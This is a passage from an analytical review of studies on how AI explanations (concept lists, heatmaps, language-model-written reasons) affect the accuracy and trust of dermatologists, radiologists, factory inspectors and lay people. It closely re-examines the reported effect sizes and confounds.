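Clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy (examining skin through a lit magnifier) tended to gain more from the explanations, though the correlation was weak, at 0.2. Those who rarely practised it were the most accurate group when the AI gave no explanations, but their accuracy fell the most when it did, perhaps because they couldn't reliably recognise the features the explanations named.

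### A small gain in the second study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested the newer system with 76 dermatologists and tracked their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, with the AI's diagnosis but no explanation. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

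The average gain of 2.8 points corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.29, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Cohen's d here is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which implies a standard deviation of almost 10 points. Each image was worth 6.25 points, so the average gain was slightly less than one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, calculated from the published figures, is roughly 0.6 to 5 points.

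Part of the gain may come from dermatologists following the AI more often. The model's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on its main test set, higher than the dermatologists' even with explanations. In the 753 diagnoses with usable eye-tracking data, dermatologists agreed with the AI 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. If all the extra agreement was with correct advice, it would add 1.9 points to accuracy in those cases. The paper's main results don't separate acceptance of correct advice from acceptance of wrong advice, so we can't tell whether dermatologists became more selective.

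### Order, repetition and the earlier result

Every dermatologist saw the plain AI first and the explanations second, on the same images in the same order. Their 2.8-point gain could therefore have come partly or entirely from seeing each lesion again or from practice with the task. Chanda and colleagues did not tell participants that the images were repeated, and they cite research showing that doctors remember medical images poorly. That research concerns radiology, as they acknowledge in the published paper, and a doctor can benefit from practice without remembering any particular image. The study could have measured the effect of repetition by including a second group that saw the plain AI both times. Giving half the dermatologists the explanations first would also have helped.

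The 2024 study used the same order and found no significant gain. The researchers suggest three reasons for the difference: the later participants gave only a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and trust; the later model was more accurate; and it showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the earlier model could show several, including doubtful ones. The last reason is plausible and useful to designers, but the researchers changed all three things at once, so its effect can't be separated from the others.

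The two gains, 0.9 and 2.8 points, may not reflect a real difference between the studies. Judging from the published P values, chance alone could easily produce a 1.9-point gap. Among clinicians whose accuracy changed at all, 60% improved in the first study and 63% in the second. The most reasonable reading of both studies is a gain of perhaps one to three points, some of which may be due to repetition.

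The 2025 study did not reproduce the link with experience either; the correlation between experience and benefit was −0.08. But it measured experience in years as a dermatologist, while the earlier study's measure was based on how often people practised dermoscopy and whether they took part in scientific discussions about it. These measures can differ, since someone who has worked in dermatology for 20 years may seldom use a dermatoscope.

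### What the gain would mean in missed melanomas

Balanced accuracy gives melanomas and moles equal weight, so a gain of 2.8 points could come from very different improvements. Suppose dermatologists examine 1,000 suspicious spots, 50 of them melanomas, and the gain carries over in full.

| Where the gain falls | Fewer missed melanomas (of 50) | Fewer false alarms (of 950 moles) |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas only | 2.8 | 0 |
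| Both equally | 1.4 | 27 |
| Moles only | 0 | 53 |

The paper's main results don't show which row is closest. Explanations could even have led doctors to miss slightly more melanomas while avoiding many more false alarms.

Clinicians can also misdiagnose a melanoma and still remove it. In the 2024 study, they could answer "nevus (excise)", meaning that they thought the spot was a mole but would remove it anyway. The researchers scored this as a diagnosis of a mole, even when the spot was a melanoma and removing it would have treated the patient. The effect of explanations on the decision to remove a spot may matter more than their effect on the diagnosis.

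The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary clinics than in the two studies. Most spots seen in clinics are clearly benign, whereas every lesion in the studies had been suspicious enough for a biopsy. Doctors in clinics also know the patient's history and can examine the rest of the skin. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* tested melanoma AI in German clinics, but it did not test explanations or how the AI affected what dermatologists decided to do.

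### Gaze as a measure of effort

The eye trackers counted fixations, as in the simulated intensive care room. Chanda and colleagues treat a higher count as a sign of greater mental effort.

| Average fixations per image | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked more when they disagreed with the AI, with or without an explanation. Disagreement may have prompted a closer look, or difficult lesions may have caused both the disagreement and the extra looking. The explanations added two or three fixations, but they also added text and outlines to look at, so the increase may not reflect harder thinking. At about 0.3 seconds per fixation, the increase is roughly a second per image, far less than the time two of the explanation methods added for the fraud analysts.

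More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, which fits the idea that experts find the important features faster. Across all participants, harder lesions drew slightly more fixations with the plain AI (a correlation of 0.14) but not with explanations (0.01). The near-zero correlation probably results from pooling two eye-tracking devices that recorded very different numbers of fixations, rather than from explanations making hard cases easier. When the researchers analysed webcam users and wearers of a dedicated tracker separately, the correlation with explanations was 0.13 in both groups.

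### Calibrated trust or confirmation bias?

In the first phase of the 2024 study, clinicians chose features from the list to justify their own diagnoses, so the researchers could compare those reasons with the AI's. The average Dice overlap was 0.27, where 1 means identical lists. If the doctor picks three features and the AI picks four, sharing one gives an overlap of about that size. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment because two clinicians judging the same lesion overlapped by only 0.28. That 0.28 also means that dermatologists who share a vocabulary often describe the same lesion differently.

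When the doctor and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if their reasons overlapped more, with a correlation of 0.23. For moles, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.1. The researchers attribute this to the AI's most common reason for calling something a mole, "melanoma simulator", which it had learned largely from one annotator and which many participants did not accept.

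Clinicians' trust in the AI depended far more on whether they agreed with its diagnosis than on how strong it reported its evidence to be. Their average trust score was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they did not, but it was almost the same whether the AI reported strong evidence (6.95) or weak evidence (6.96).

Trusting an adviser more when it agrees with you can be rational. Suppose a doctor is right 66% of the time, the AI is right 81% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI is then right in 89% of the cases where they agree and 69% of the cases where they disagree. So the doctor should trust the AI less when they disagree, but still usually prefer its answer to her own. In practice, their errors are correlated because some melanomas look harmless to everyone, so agreement is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

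Overlapping reasons justify extra trust only if diagnoses with more overlap are more often correct. The 2024 paper does not report whether they are, but its data are published, so someone could check. More overlap may not mean greater accuracy, because the AI learned its reasons from dermatologists and may have learned their mistakes too. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, compared expert annotations of the same diseases on light and dark skin. The odds that annotators had marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If they marked it in half of the light-skinned cases, for example, they would have marked it in about 15% of the dark-skinned ones. A model trained on these annotations reproduced the pattern on new images. A dermatologist who overlooks redness on dark skin could become more confident in her error because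 such a model makes it too.

Experiments with other specialists show that people do respond to agreement this way. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and later with an AI. Experts followed the AI's figure more closely when it was close to their mistaken estimate, and agreement with the AI generally made them more confident. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that mental health professionals and psychology students trusted advice more when it matched their first diagnosis. Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study of ear infections in which almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and those cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

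Most of this evidence concerns advice that matches the doctor's own judgment rather than explanations that match it, but an explanation gives the doctor one more thing to agree with. Chanda and colleagues warn that heatmaps encourage confirmation bias, because a doctor who finds a genuine melanoma feature in the highlighted area may assume that the model used it. If the explanation names the feature, she doesn't have to guess, but she may still treat a familiar reason as proof that the diagnosis is correct.

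Clinicians' trust in the 2024 study depended mainly on whether the AI agreed with them. Their indifference to its stated certainty is the clearest sign that this trust was poorly calibrated. The researchers had adjusted the certainty scores to match how often the model was right about each feature, so weak evidence should have been a useful warning.

Letting doctors test how a model's diagnosis changes might work better than showing them an explanation. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise a model that also diagnoses from named features, with sliders to change each feature and see the diagnosis update. The model was right on 70% of the study's images. The clinicians agreed with its diagnosis on 82% of the images where they didn't use the sliders, but accepted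 its original diagnosis on only 66% of the images where they did.

Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but doctors probably used the sliders when they already had doubts. Those who used them were no more accurate overall (78.6%, against 78.0% for those who didn't), and the study had no prediction-only condition for the clinicians. The doctors' changes often made the list of features more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis, apparently because the model weighs the features differently than a dermatologist does.

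## Factory inspectors and radiologists using heatmaps

Dermatologists recognised the features that the AI named, but this did not tell them whether the diagnosis was right. In some jobs, an explanation can show experts where to check the AI's answer. If a heatmap marks one corner of a circuit board, an inspector can look there and see whether a component is missing. The clearest gain from heatmaps among professionals comes from an experiment on inspecting circuit boards.

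### Two experiments with one design

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report two preregistered experiments, one with workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland and one with radiologists in the United States. They randomly assigned each person to see an AI's score from 0 to 100, either alone or with a heatmap. Participants knew that a score below 90 suggested a problem and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did.

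The 48 factory workers had almost 14 years' experience on average. Each had 35 minutes to judge photographs of 200 circuit boards, or about ten seconds per board, and 28 of the boards were defective. They could compare each photograph with a picture of a faultless board, as they do in their normal work. The 113 radiologists each had 35 minutes to check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which were present in seven.

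On its own, the AI had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the boards and found 26 of the 28 defects. On the X-rays, its balanced accuracy was 82.2% and it found five of the seven lesions.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 26 | 61 | 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
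| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the share of defects they found by 11 points (3.6 to 18.4). A worker with only the score missed about five of the 28 defects and rejected about eight of the 172 good boards, while a worker with heatmaps missed two and rejected fewer than one. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone. The radiologists' balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3), but they did not find more lesions. Neither group took longer with heatmaps.

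The factory result holds up well when the analysis changes. Senoner and colleagues excluded the six workers who ran out of time, five of whom had no heatmap. With all 56 workers included, the gain was 8.1 points. The radiologists' result is a little less robust. Under one of the eight combinations of exclusion rules the researchers tried, the gain fell to 4.0 points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

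### Checking a marked spot

Senoner and colleagues think heatmaps helped because they let experts check the AI's prediction against their own knowledge. A worker who sees only a score of 70 knows that something may be wrong somewhere on the board. If she searches and finds nothing, she can't tell whether the AI was mistaken or she missed the defect. With a heatmap, she can compare the marked spot with the same spot on the faultless board.

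The factory heatmaps were especially suited to helping inspectors find defects. The AI had learned from 200 pictures of faultless boards, and it scored each new board by its similarity to them. The heatmap coloured the areas that differed most from a faultless board. It may also have revealed defects that the score missed, because one wrong component might barely change a board's score, leaving it above 90, but still show up as a bright spot. The researchers describe the heatmap as adding no information from the AI's perspective, since the score is the same, but it shows the worker where a suspected defect is, which the score does not.

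With heatmaps, workers overruled 96.9% of the AI's mistakes, up from 86.4%, but the AI was wrong about only five boards, so the increase is about half a board per worker. Most of the gain came from workers following correct scores on about ten more boards each. The evidence that heatmaps help people catch an AI's mistakes is therefore weaker than one might expect from 9,600 judgements, since five different mistakes might have been harder to see.

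The researchers repeated the factory task with 288 people recruited online, who had no experience inspecting circuit boards. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 87.6%, almost as large a gain as the workers'. Heatmaps also raised the share of the AI's mistakes they overruled from 65.8% to 79.1%. This supports the idea that people were checking the marked spots. It also suggests that the check took little expertise, at least when people could compare the board with a faultless one.

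### When an explanation makes an answer easier to check

The factory result fits the argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In practice, this means checking the answer must take less effort than working it out from scratch. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning.

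Their main example is a maze. An AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit and draws it. Finding a path could take a long time, but anyone can follow the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's claim but can't refute it, because another path may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall. Some questions are also harder to check. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest and draws only the path to its chosen exit, the person still has to find the other two paths.

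The same type of explanation can therefore succeed at one task and fail at another. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a reliable article, the reader can confirm the answer from those words alone. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer might end by calling the film terrible.

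Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either could alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had the same effect without an explanation. This evidence is limited because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, and the five successes involved mazes and question answering instead of professional work. The factory experiment is a better test of the rule because it was not among the studies they sorted and it used a real job.

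### A missing component and an enlarged heart

A heatmap is useful for spotting a missing component, because an inspector can confirm the defect or rule it out there with one look at the marked spot. It helps little with an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, because the doctor already knows where the heart is and still has to compare its width with the width of the chest, as she would without the AI.

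In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each from a list of 14 options. The findings were enlarged hearts, lumps in the lung, and fluid or air around the lung. When the AI was right, physicians were correct 64% of the time with its diagnosis alone and 65% when they could also open a heatmap. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 27% of the time with its diagnosis alone and 25% when they could also open a heatmap.

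This fits the rule only loosely. Each physician judged just three X-rays with heatmaps available, and the margins of error were 12 points or more, so the study could easily have missed a gain as large as the one among Senoner's radiologists. Solomon and colleagues also argue that heatmaps do not let physicians verify a diagnosis, and they tested an alternative that showed four confirmed examples of the suggested disease. With these examples, physicians' accuracy was 69% when the AI was right and 27% when it was wrong. Both figures are also within the margin of error of their accuracy when they saw only the AI's diagnosis.

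Some medical questions can't be answered by checking a single spot on an image. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. An AI model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The effect of the model's explanations, which relied on typical example images, varied between sonographers, and some did worse with them.

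The choice of task may also explain why heatmaps helped so little in the hospital trial with the deliberately biased model. A shadow on the lung may come from pneumonia or heart failure, and a heatmap that points to the shadow doesn't identify the cause. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the biased heatmaps may also have reduced clinicians' trust in the sound ones.

### The radiologists' gain came from healthy X-rays

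The radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, so their improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 14 to 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays. Nearly all of that improvement must have been on X-rays that the AI had correctly scored as clear. The published figures therefore suggest that heatmaps didn't help by letting radiologists check a marked spot for a lump, although this should be nearly as easy as checking for a missing component.

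On those X-rays there was no lesion for the heatmap to mark. Perhaps a radiologist who was unsure about a faint shadow dismissed it because the heatmap did not mark it. That would have worked well here, because the AI was right about 40 of the 42 X-rays it cleared. But she would have been relying on the AI rather than verifying its answer. As with the maze, an unmarked area does not prove that nothing is there.

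Radiologists with heatmaps accepted at least about 60% of the AI's false alarms, in which it reported a lesion in a healthy lung. The heatmap should have been most useful in these cases, since the radiologist could look at the marked spot and find nothing. The AI made five mistakes, three false alarms and two missed lesions, and the radiologists overruled 2.5 of the five on average. They missed so few lesions overall that at least 1.3 of those 2.5 must have been lesions the AI had missed, so they overruled at most 1.2 of the three false alarms. Three X-rays are too few to generalise from, but they show that a marked spot can remain ambiguous after an expert has looked at it.

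Radiologists with heatmaps also overruled slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes in total, 50.8% compared with 57.7% for those without. The difference is about a third of an X-ray per person and may be due to chance. Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains to experts following the AI more when it was right and overruling it more when it was wrong, but only the factory inspectors overruled it more when it was wrong.

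However, the heatmaps raised radiologists' acceptance of right advice by 9.7 percentage points and of wrong advice by only 6.9, so they did more than make radiologists compliant. At those rates, heatmaps would increase the number of correct judgements if the AI was right in more than about 42% of cases. In the invented example at the start, the AI had to be right more than 78% of the time for the persuasive explanations to do the same.

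The gain would probably be smaller in a hospital. Lung nodules appear on about one in 500 chest X-rays, but 14% of the X-rays in the experiment showed a lesion. Radiologists who saw only the score reported lesions in about a third of the healthy X-rays. If they did that at work, then for every patient with a nodule they would send about 160 healthy people for further scans. They presumably raise far fewer false alarms in practice, so a heatmap would have fewer to prevent.

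### Annotated brain scans

In a larger medical experiment, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Everyone read each scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Here too, the annotations made participants more willing to accept correct advice, and they improved performance and confidence, especially on difficult scans that did show bleeding.

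Doctors can reject advice only in sessions with AI, so the finding on underreliance must reflect what the annotations added to the prediction. The size of the benefit is less clear. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the version published in The Lancet Digital Health, gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses 75% of scans correctly would improve to about 85%. But the odds ratio compares correct, annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the effect of the prediction, as the Prescience results did. In the same comparison, doctors were 1.8 seconds faster per scan, but the difference was not significant (the interval ran from 3.8 seconds faster to 0.2 slower).

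Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. This is partly because the AI was right on 80% of the scans, which gave doctors four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. However, *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, also found that ignoring the AI was the more common and more damaging problem. Where that is true, even a mark that mainly persuades people to follow the AI could be useful.

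### Would a plain box do as well?

If heatmaps help by showing people where to look, a simple box around the suspected defect might work just as well, but Senoner and colleagues did not test one. Boxes saved eye specialists time in the diabetic retinopathy study, which did not compare them with heatmaps. A heatmap can show several weak suspicions at once, which a single box can't. A box has a clearer edge and, if drawn only as an outline, covers less of the image.

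Either kind of mark has to be in the right place. Senoner and colleagues checked the X-ray heatmaps, made with Grad-CAM, against maps from two other methods on the eight X-rays where the AI had reported a lesion. The average correlation was 0.92 with one method and 0.63 with the other. The methods highlighted similar areas, but they could all have highlighted the wrong one. Chapagai and colleagues found that misplaced maps were common enough to matter on the X-rays from Stanford. A misplaced mark could draw a radiologist's attention away from a real lesion.

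Neither experiment included a placebo, such as a heatmap with its bright spot in a random place. This matters because analysts in the fraud study did about as well with random features as with real ones. A placebo is less likely to have matched the real heatmaps in the factory, because workers could see for themselves whether the marked component was faulty. It might have come closer among the radiologists, who improved mostly on X-rays with no abnormalities.

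Novak and colleagues (2026) describe qER, a commercial program that marks suspected abnormalities on head scans for doctors. It lists each abnormality with the relevant slices and an overlay showing the location. If it detects none of its target abnormalities, it reports only that it analysed the scan and found none. A doctor can check a reported abnormality by looking at the marked slices, but she has to read the whole scan to check a negative result.

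## Physicians reading explanations written by language models

A heatmap can only mark part of an image, but a language model can give reasons for its answer in the words doctors use with each other. In a study by Kayser and colleagues, doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays ranked written explanations above heatmaps, yet accepted more of the AI's mistakes when text was the only explanation they had. The results of two later experiments with qualified physicians seem to conflict. Primary care physicians gained least from an AI when it gave written reasons, while radiologists gained most when it set out its reasoning step by step.

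### How a language model explains a diagnosis

A language model writes text in small pieces, each fitted to its instructions and what it has already written. If the instructions give a diagnosis and ask for the reasons behind it, the text that fits best is an argument for that diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is wrong.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one model chose a diagnosis from a photograph of skin, and GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the explanation. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and told it to explain the reason for the diagnosis, list only criteria it was certain of, and say nothing else.

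GPT-4V received no information about how the first model had reached its answer. If that model had classified a mole as a melanoma because of a pen mark beside it, GPT-4V couldn't have detected this and would have looked for an uneven border or several colours instead. Its text could therefore describe the photograph accurately without explaining why the first model chose melanoma.

This method also produces plausible reasons for wrong answers. When the first model mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V's reasons included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the text rarely described signs that were absent from the image. More often, it listed textbook criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly.

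The chest X-ray text was more closely connected to the diagnosis, because one network produced both from the same internal representation of the image. Kayser and colleagues therefore class the text as self-explaining rather than post-hoc. But the network produced the diagnosis first, so the text could not have influenced it. The network also learned from radiologists' reports when to use hedged wording, such as saying that a shadow "may represent" pneumonia. This wording may reflect how radiologists describe similar shadows rather than how uncertain the network's diagnosis is.

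In the radiologists' experiment, GPT-4 read the case and reasoned step by step in writing towards a diagnosis, a method known as chain-of-thought. This reasoning can affect the diagnosis because each new piece of text depends on the earlier ones, though factors that don't appear in the text may also influence it. All three research teams judged whether the explanations were medically correct, but none tested whether they matched the computation behind the answer.

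### Skin diagnoses by physicians and lay people

Xu and colleagues gave different tasks to physicians and lay people. The 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI was right about ten of them. The 153 primary care physicians, who had six years' experience on average, also saw 12 photographs but listed their three most likely diagnoses for each. Most of their cases were eczema, Lyme disease, a harmless rash called pityriasis rosea, or a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was correct about 79% of the time on these cases.

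The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence (the prediction-only condition). The others added a heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or GPT-4V's written reasons. Some participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's answer, and the table shows how much their accuracy then changed, in percentage points. For physicians, it shows the change for their first-choice diagnosis and for all three of their diagnoses.

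| Display | Lay people, all images | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, first choice | Physicians, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Lay people gained the most from correct AI advice, and lost the most from wrong advice, when it came with written reasons. Compared with the prediction alone, the reasons added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 to the loss. The added loss was not significant on its own (P = 0.108), but the reasons significantly widened the gap between results with right and wrong advice (P = 0.032). At these rates, written reasons would help lay people on average if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. It was right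 83% of the time in the experiment, so their overall result was slightly better with written reasons, though that difference could be chance.

Across all four displays, the AI raised lay people's accuracy by 11.1 points on moles but only 0.5 points on melanomas. Most of the improvement was in recognizing harmless moles, so an average gain could still be of little help to someone with a melanoma.

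On their own, the physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time and included it among their three answers 16% of the time. With the AI, these figures were about 33% and 60%. The physicians often seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first.

Physicians' first choices improved most with the prediction alone and least with written reasons, but the difference of 8.1 points was not significant. The paper gives P = 0.268 in its text and 0.205 in a supplementary table, and the interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better. In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) says that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction, but the experiment can't establish that. If all three answers count, the physicians who saw heatmaps had the largest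 gain.

Written reasons improved the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 with no AI. When the AI was wrong, the match was also better with written reasons than with the other displays. Xu and colleagues suggest that the physicians were wary of the written reasons and therefore thought harder.

This result is promising but is based on few people. The published significance level implies that the correlation of 0.49 was calculated across about 26 physicians, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. The correlation shows only that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate. It doesn't show whether the text helped a physician recognize which of her own answers were doubtful, which she needs to know when deciding whether to refer a patient.

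### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays, while the lay people's accuracy fell by 15 to 21 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia University, calls expertise a firewall.

But the physicians' initial accuracy was low, so wrong advice could not reduce it much. The lay people started at 69.7%, so they had many right answers to abandon. A physician who first wrote "psoriasis" for a case of Lyme disease and then switched to the AI's wrong answer, "eczema", was wrong both times, so following the bad advice did not change her score.

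The experiment could have missed considerable overreliance because wrong advice put very few correct answers at risk. The AI gave each physician wrong advice about 2.5 times on average. If the physicians were right in 11.5% of these cases before seeing the advice, the 153 physicians together had about 44 correct answers to lose, or 11 for each display. The before-and-after comparison covered even fewer because it included only the physicians who judged the cases before seeing the advice.

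The physicians also rejected a lot of correct advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' first choices were right only 33% of the time, so they put its correct diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases where it had one. Some of their apparent resistance to the AI's mistakes may have been a general reluctance to put its answer first. Counting how often they switched to a wrong diagnosis the AI had suggested would be a better test. The researchers offer their data to other scientists who want to try this.

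### Medical students and the measure of deference

The physicians and the lay people did different tasks, but Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, so students and physicians can be compared on the same task. They called participants who gave no correct answers when the AI was wrong "deferential". The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was 7.3 points lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease.

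This measure can't distinguish deference to the AI from lack of knowledge. A physician who ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of getting every case wrong if the AI gave her wrong advice on two or three. The study would then label her deferential. Students who know less would get the label more often even if they ignored the AI just as completely. The analysis adjusted for self-reported knowledge of skin disease, but people judge their own knowledge imperfectly.

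The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. They may be right, but the measure would produce the same pattern even if nobody followed the AI.

People with 10 to 20 years of clinical experience were less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years, but people with five to ten years or more than 20 did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group. Columbia DBMI says resilience rose directly with experience, but these estimates do not show a steady rise.

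It is still plausible that students rely on AI more than physicians do. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. The results from lay people fit this account, but the comparison between students and physicians adds only a little support.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

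Some participants did not judge the photograph on their own first. They saw it together with the AI's answer, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered that diagnosis with the answer hidden. Seeing the answer immediately could increase anchoring.

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between people who judged first and people who saw the AI's output first. Lay people who judged first scored 0.5 points higher and physicians who judged first scored 2 points lower, both well within the range of chance.

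Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, because showing the AI's diagnosis first increased the share of deferential participants. The increase was largest among physicians who read written reasons, at 19 percentage points, but after adjustment for other factors it was 12.1 points and not significant (P = 0.150). Among lay people, the adjusted increase was between 7 and 10 points for every display. It was smallest with written reasons and not significant for any display. These figures also rely on the same flawed measure of deference.

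Asking clinicians to judge first may still be sensible. It did not noticeably reduce accuracy here, and it records the physician's own judgment. However, deciding twice takes more time and may reduce the benefit of the advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which general practitioners became more accurate when they saw suggested diagnoses early but gained little from late ones. Xu's physicians gained a great deal from late advice, perhaps because few of them already had a firm diagnosis.

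### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, who had almost 14 years of medical experience on average. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case consisted of a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists wrote their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

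The researchers randomly assigned physicians to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The model was already old when the experiment ran in late 2025. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, which comes close to a prediction-only condition. Another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third saw one diagnosis with the reasoning that led to it.

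In the table, acceptance means the radiologist's diagnosis matched the AI's or, when the AI gave a list, the first diagnosis on it. The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations.

| Advice | AI right | Gain over no AI, in points | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 69–75% |
| List of five | 65% (first suggestion) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 20–37% |
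| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 70% |

Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that significantly improved on working without AI. It outperformed the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists assess the advice, so they could follow it when it was right and override it when it was wrong.

The overruling rates do not support the second half of that conclusion, that reading the reasoning made radiologists better at rejecting mistakes. Radiologists who saw the reasoning overruled 70% of the wrong diagnoses. Those who saw the bare diagnosis overruled 69% or 75%, depending on whether any explanation that came with it was right.

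Radiologists who overruled the AI also did not necessarily find the right answer. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so those who saw its reasoning scored below 80%. About 74 percentage points of their score came from accepting correct advice, so they must have reached the correct diagnosis in fewer than a third of the cases where the advice was wrong.

### Where the seven points came from

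The group sizes and published percentages imply that radiologists accepted correct advice in about 340 of 460 decisions (73.9%) when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and in 320 of 480 (66.7%) when they saw only the diagnosis. This 7.2-point difference is the entire advantage of the reasoning.

Much of that difference may come from the AI rather than its readers. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The extra correct diagnosis, accepted 89% of the time, accounts for up to 4.4 points. The remaining 2.8 points or so come from radiologists accepting 92% of correct advice instead of 89%.

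If asking a model to reason in steps makes it more accurate, a hospital benefits even if the staff never read the reasoning. But one extra correct case out of 20 could easily be luck, and it doesn't show whether the explanation helps the reader.

Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways of separating the two effects, with mixed results:

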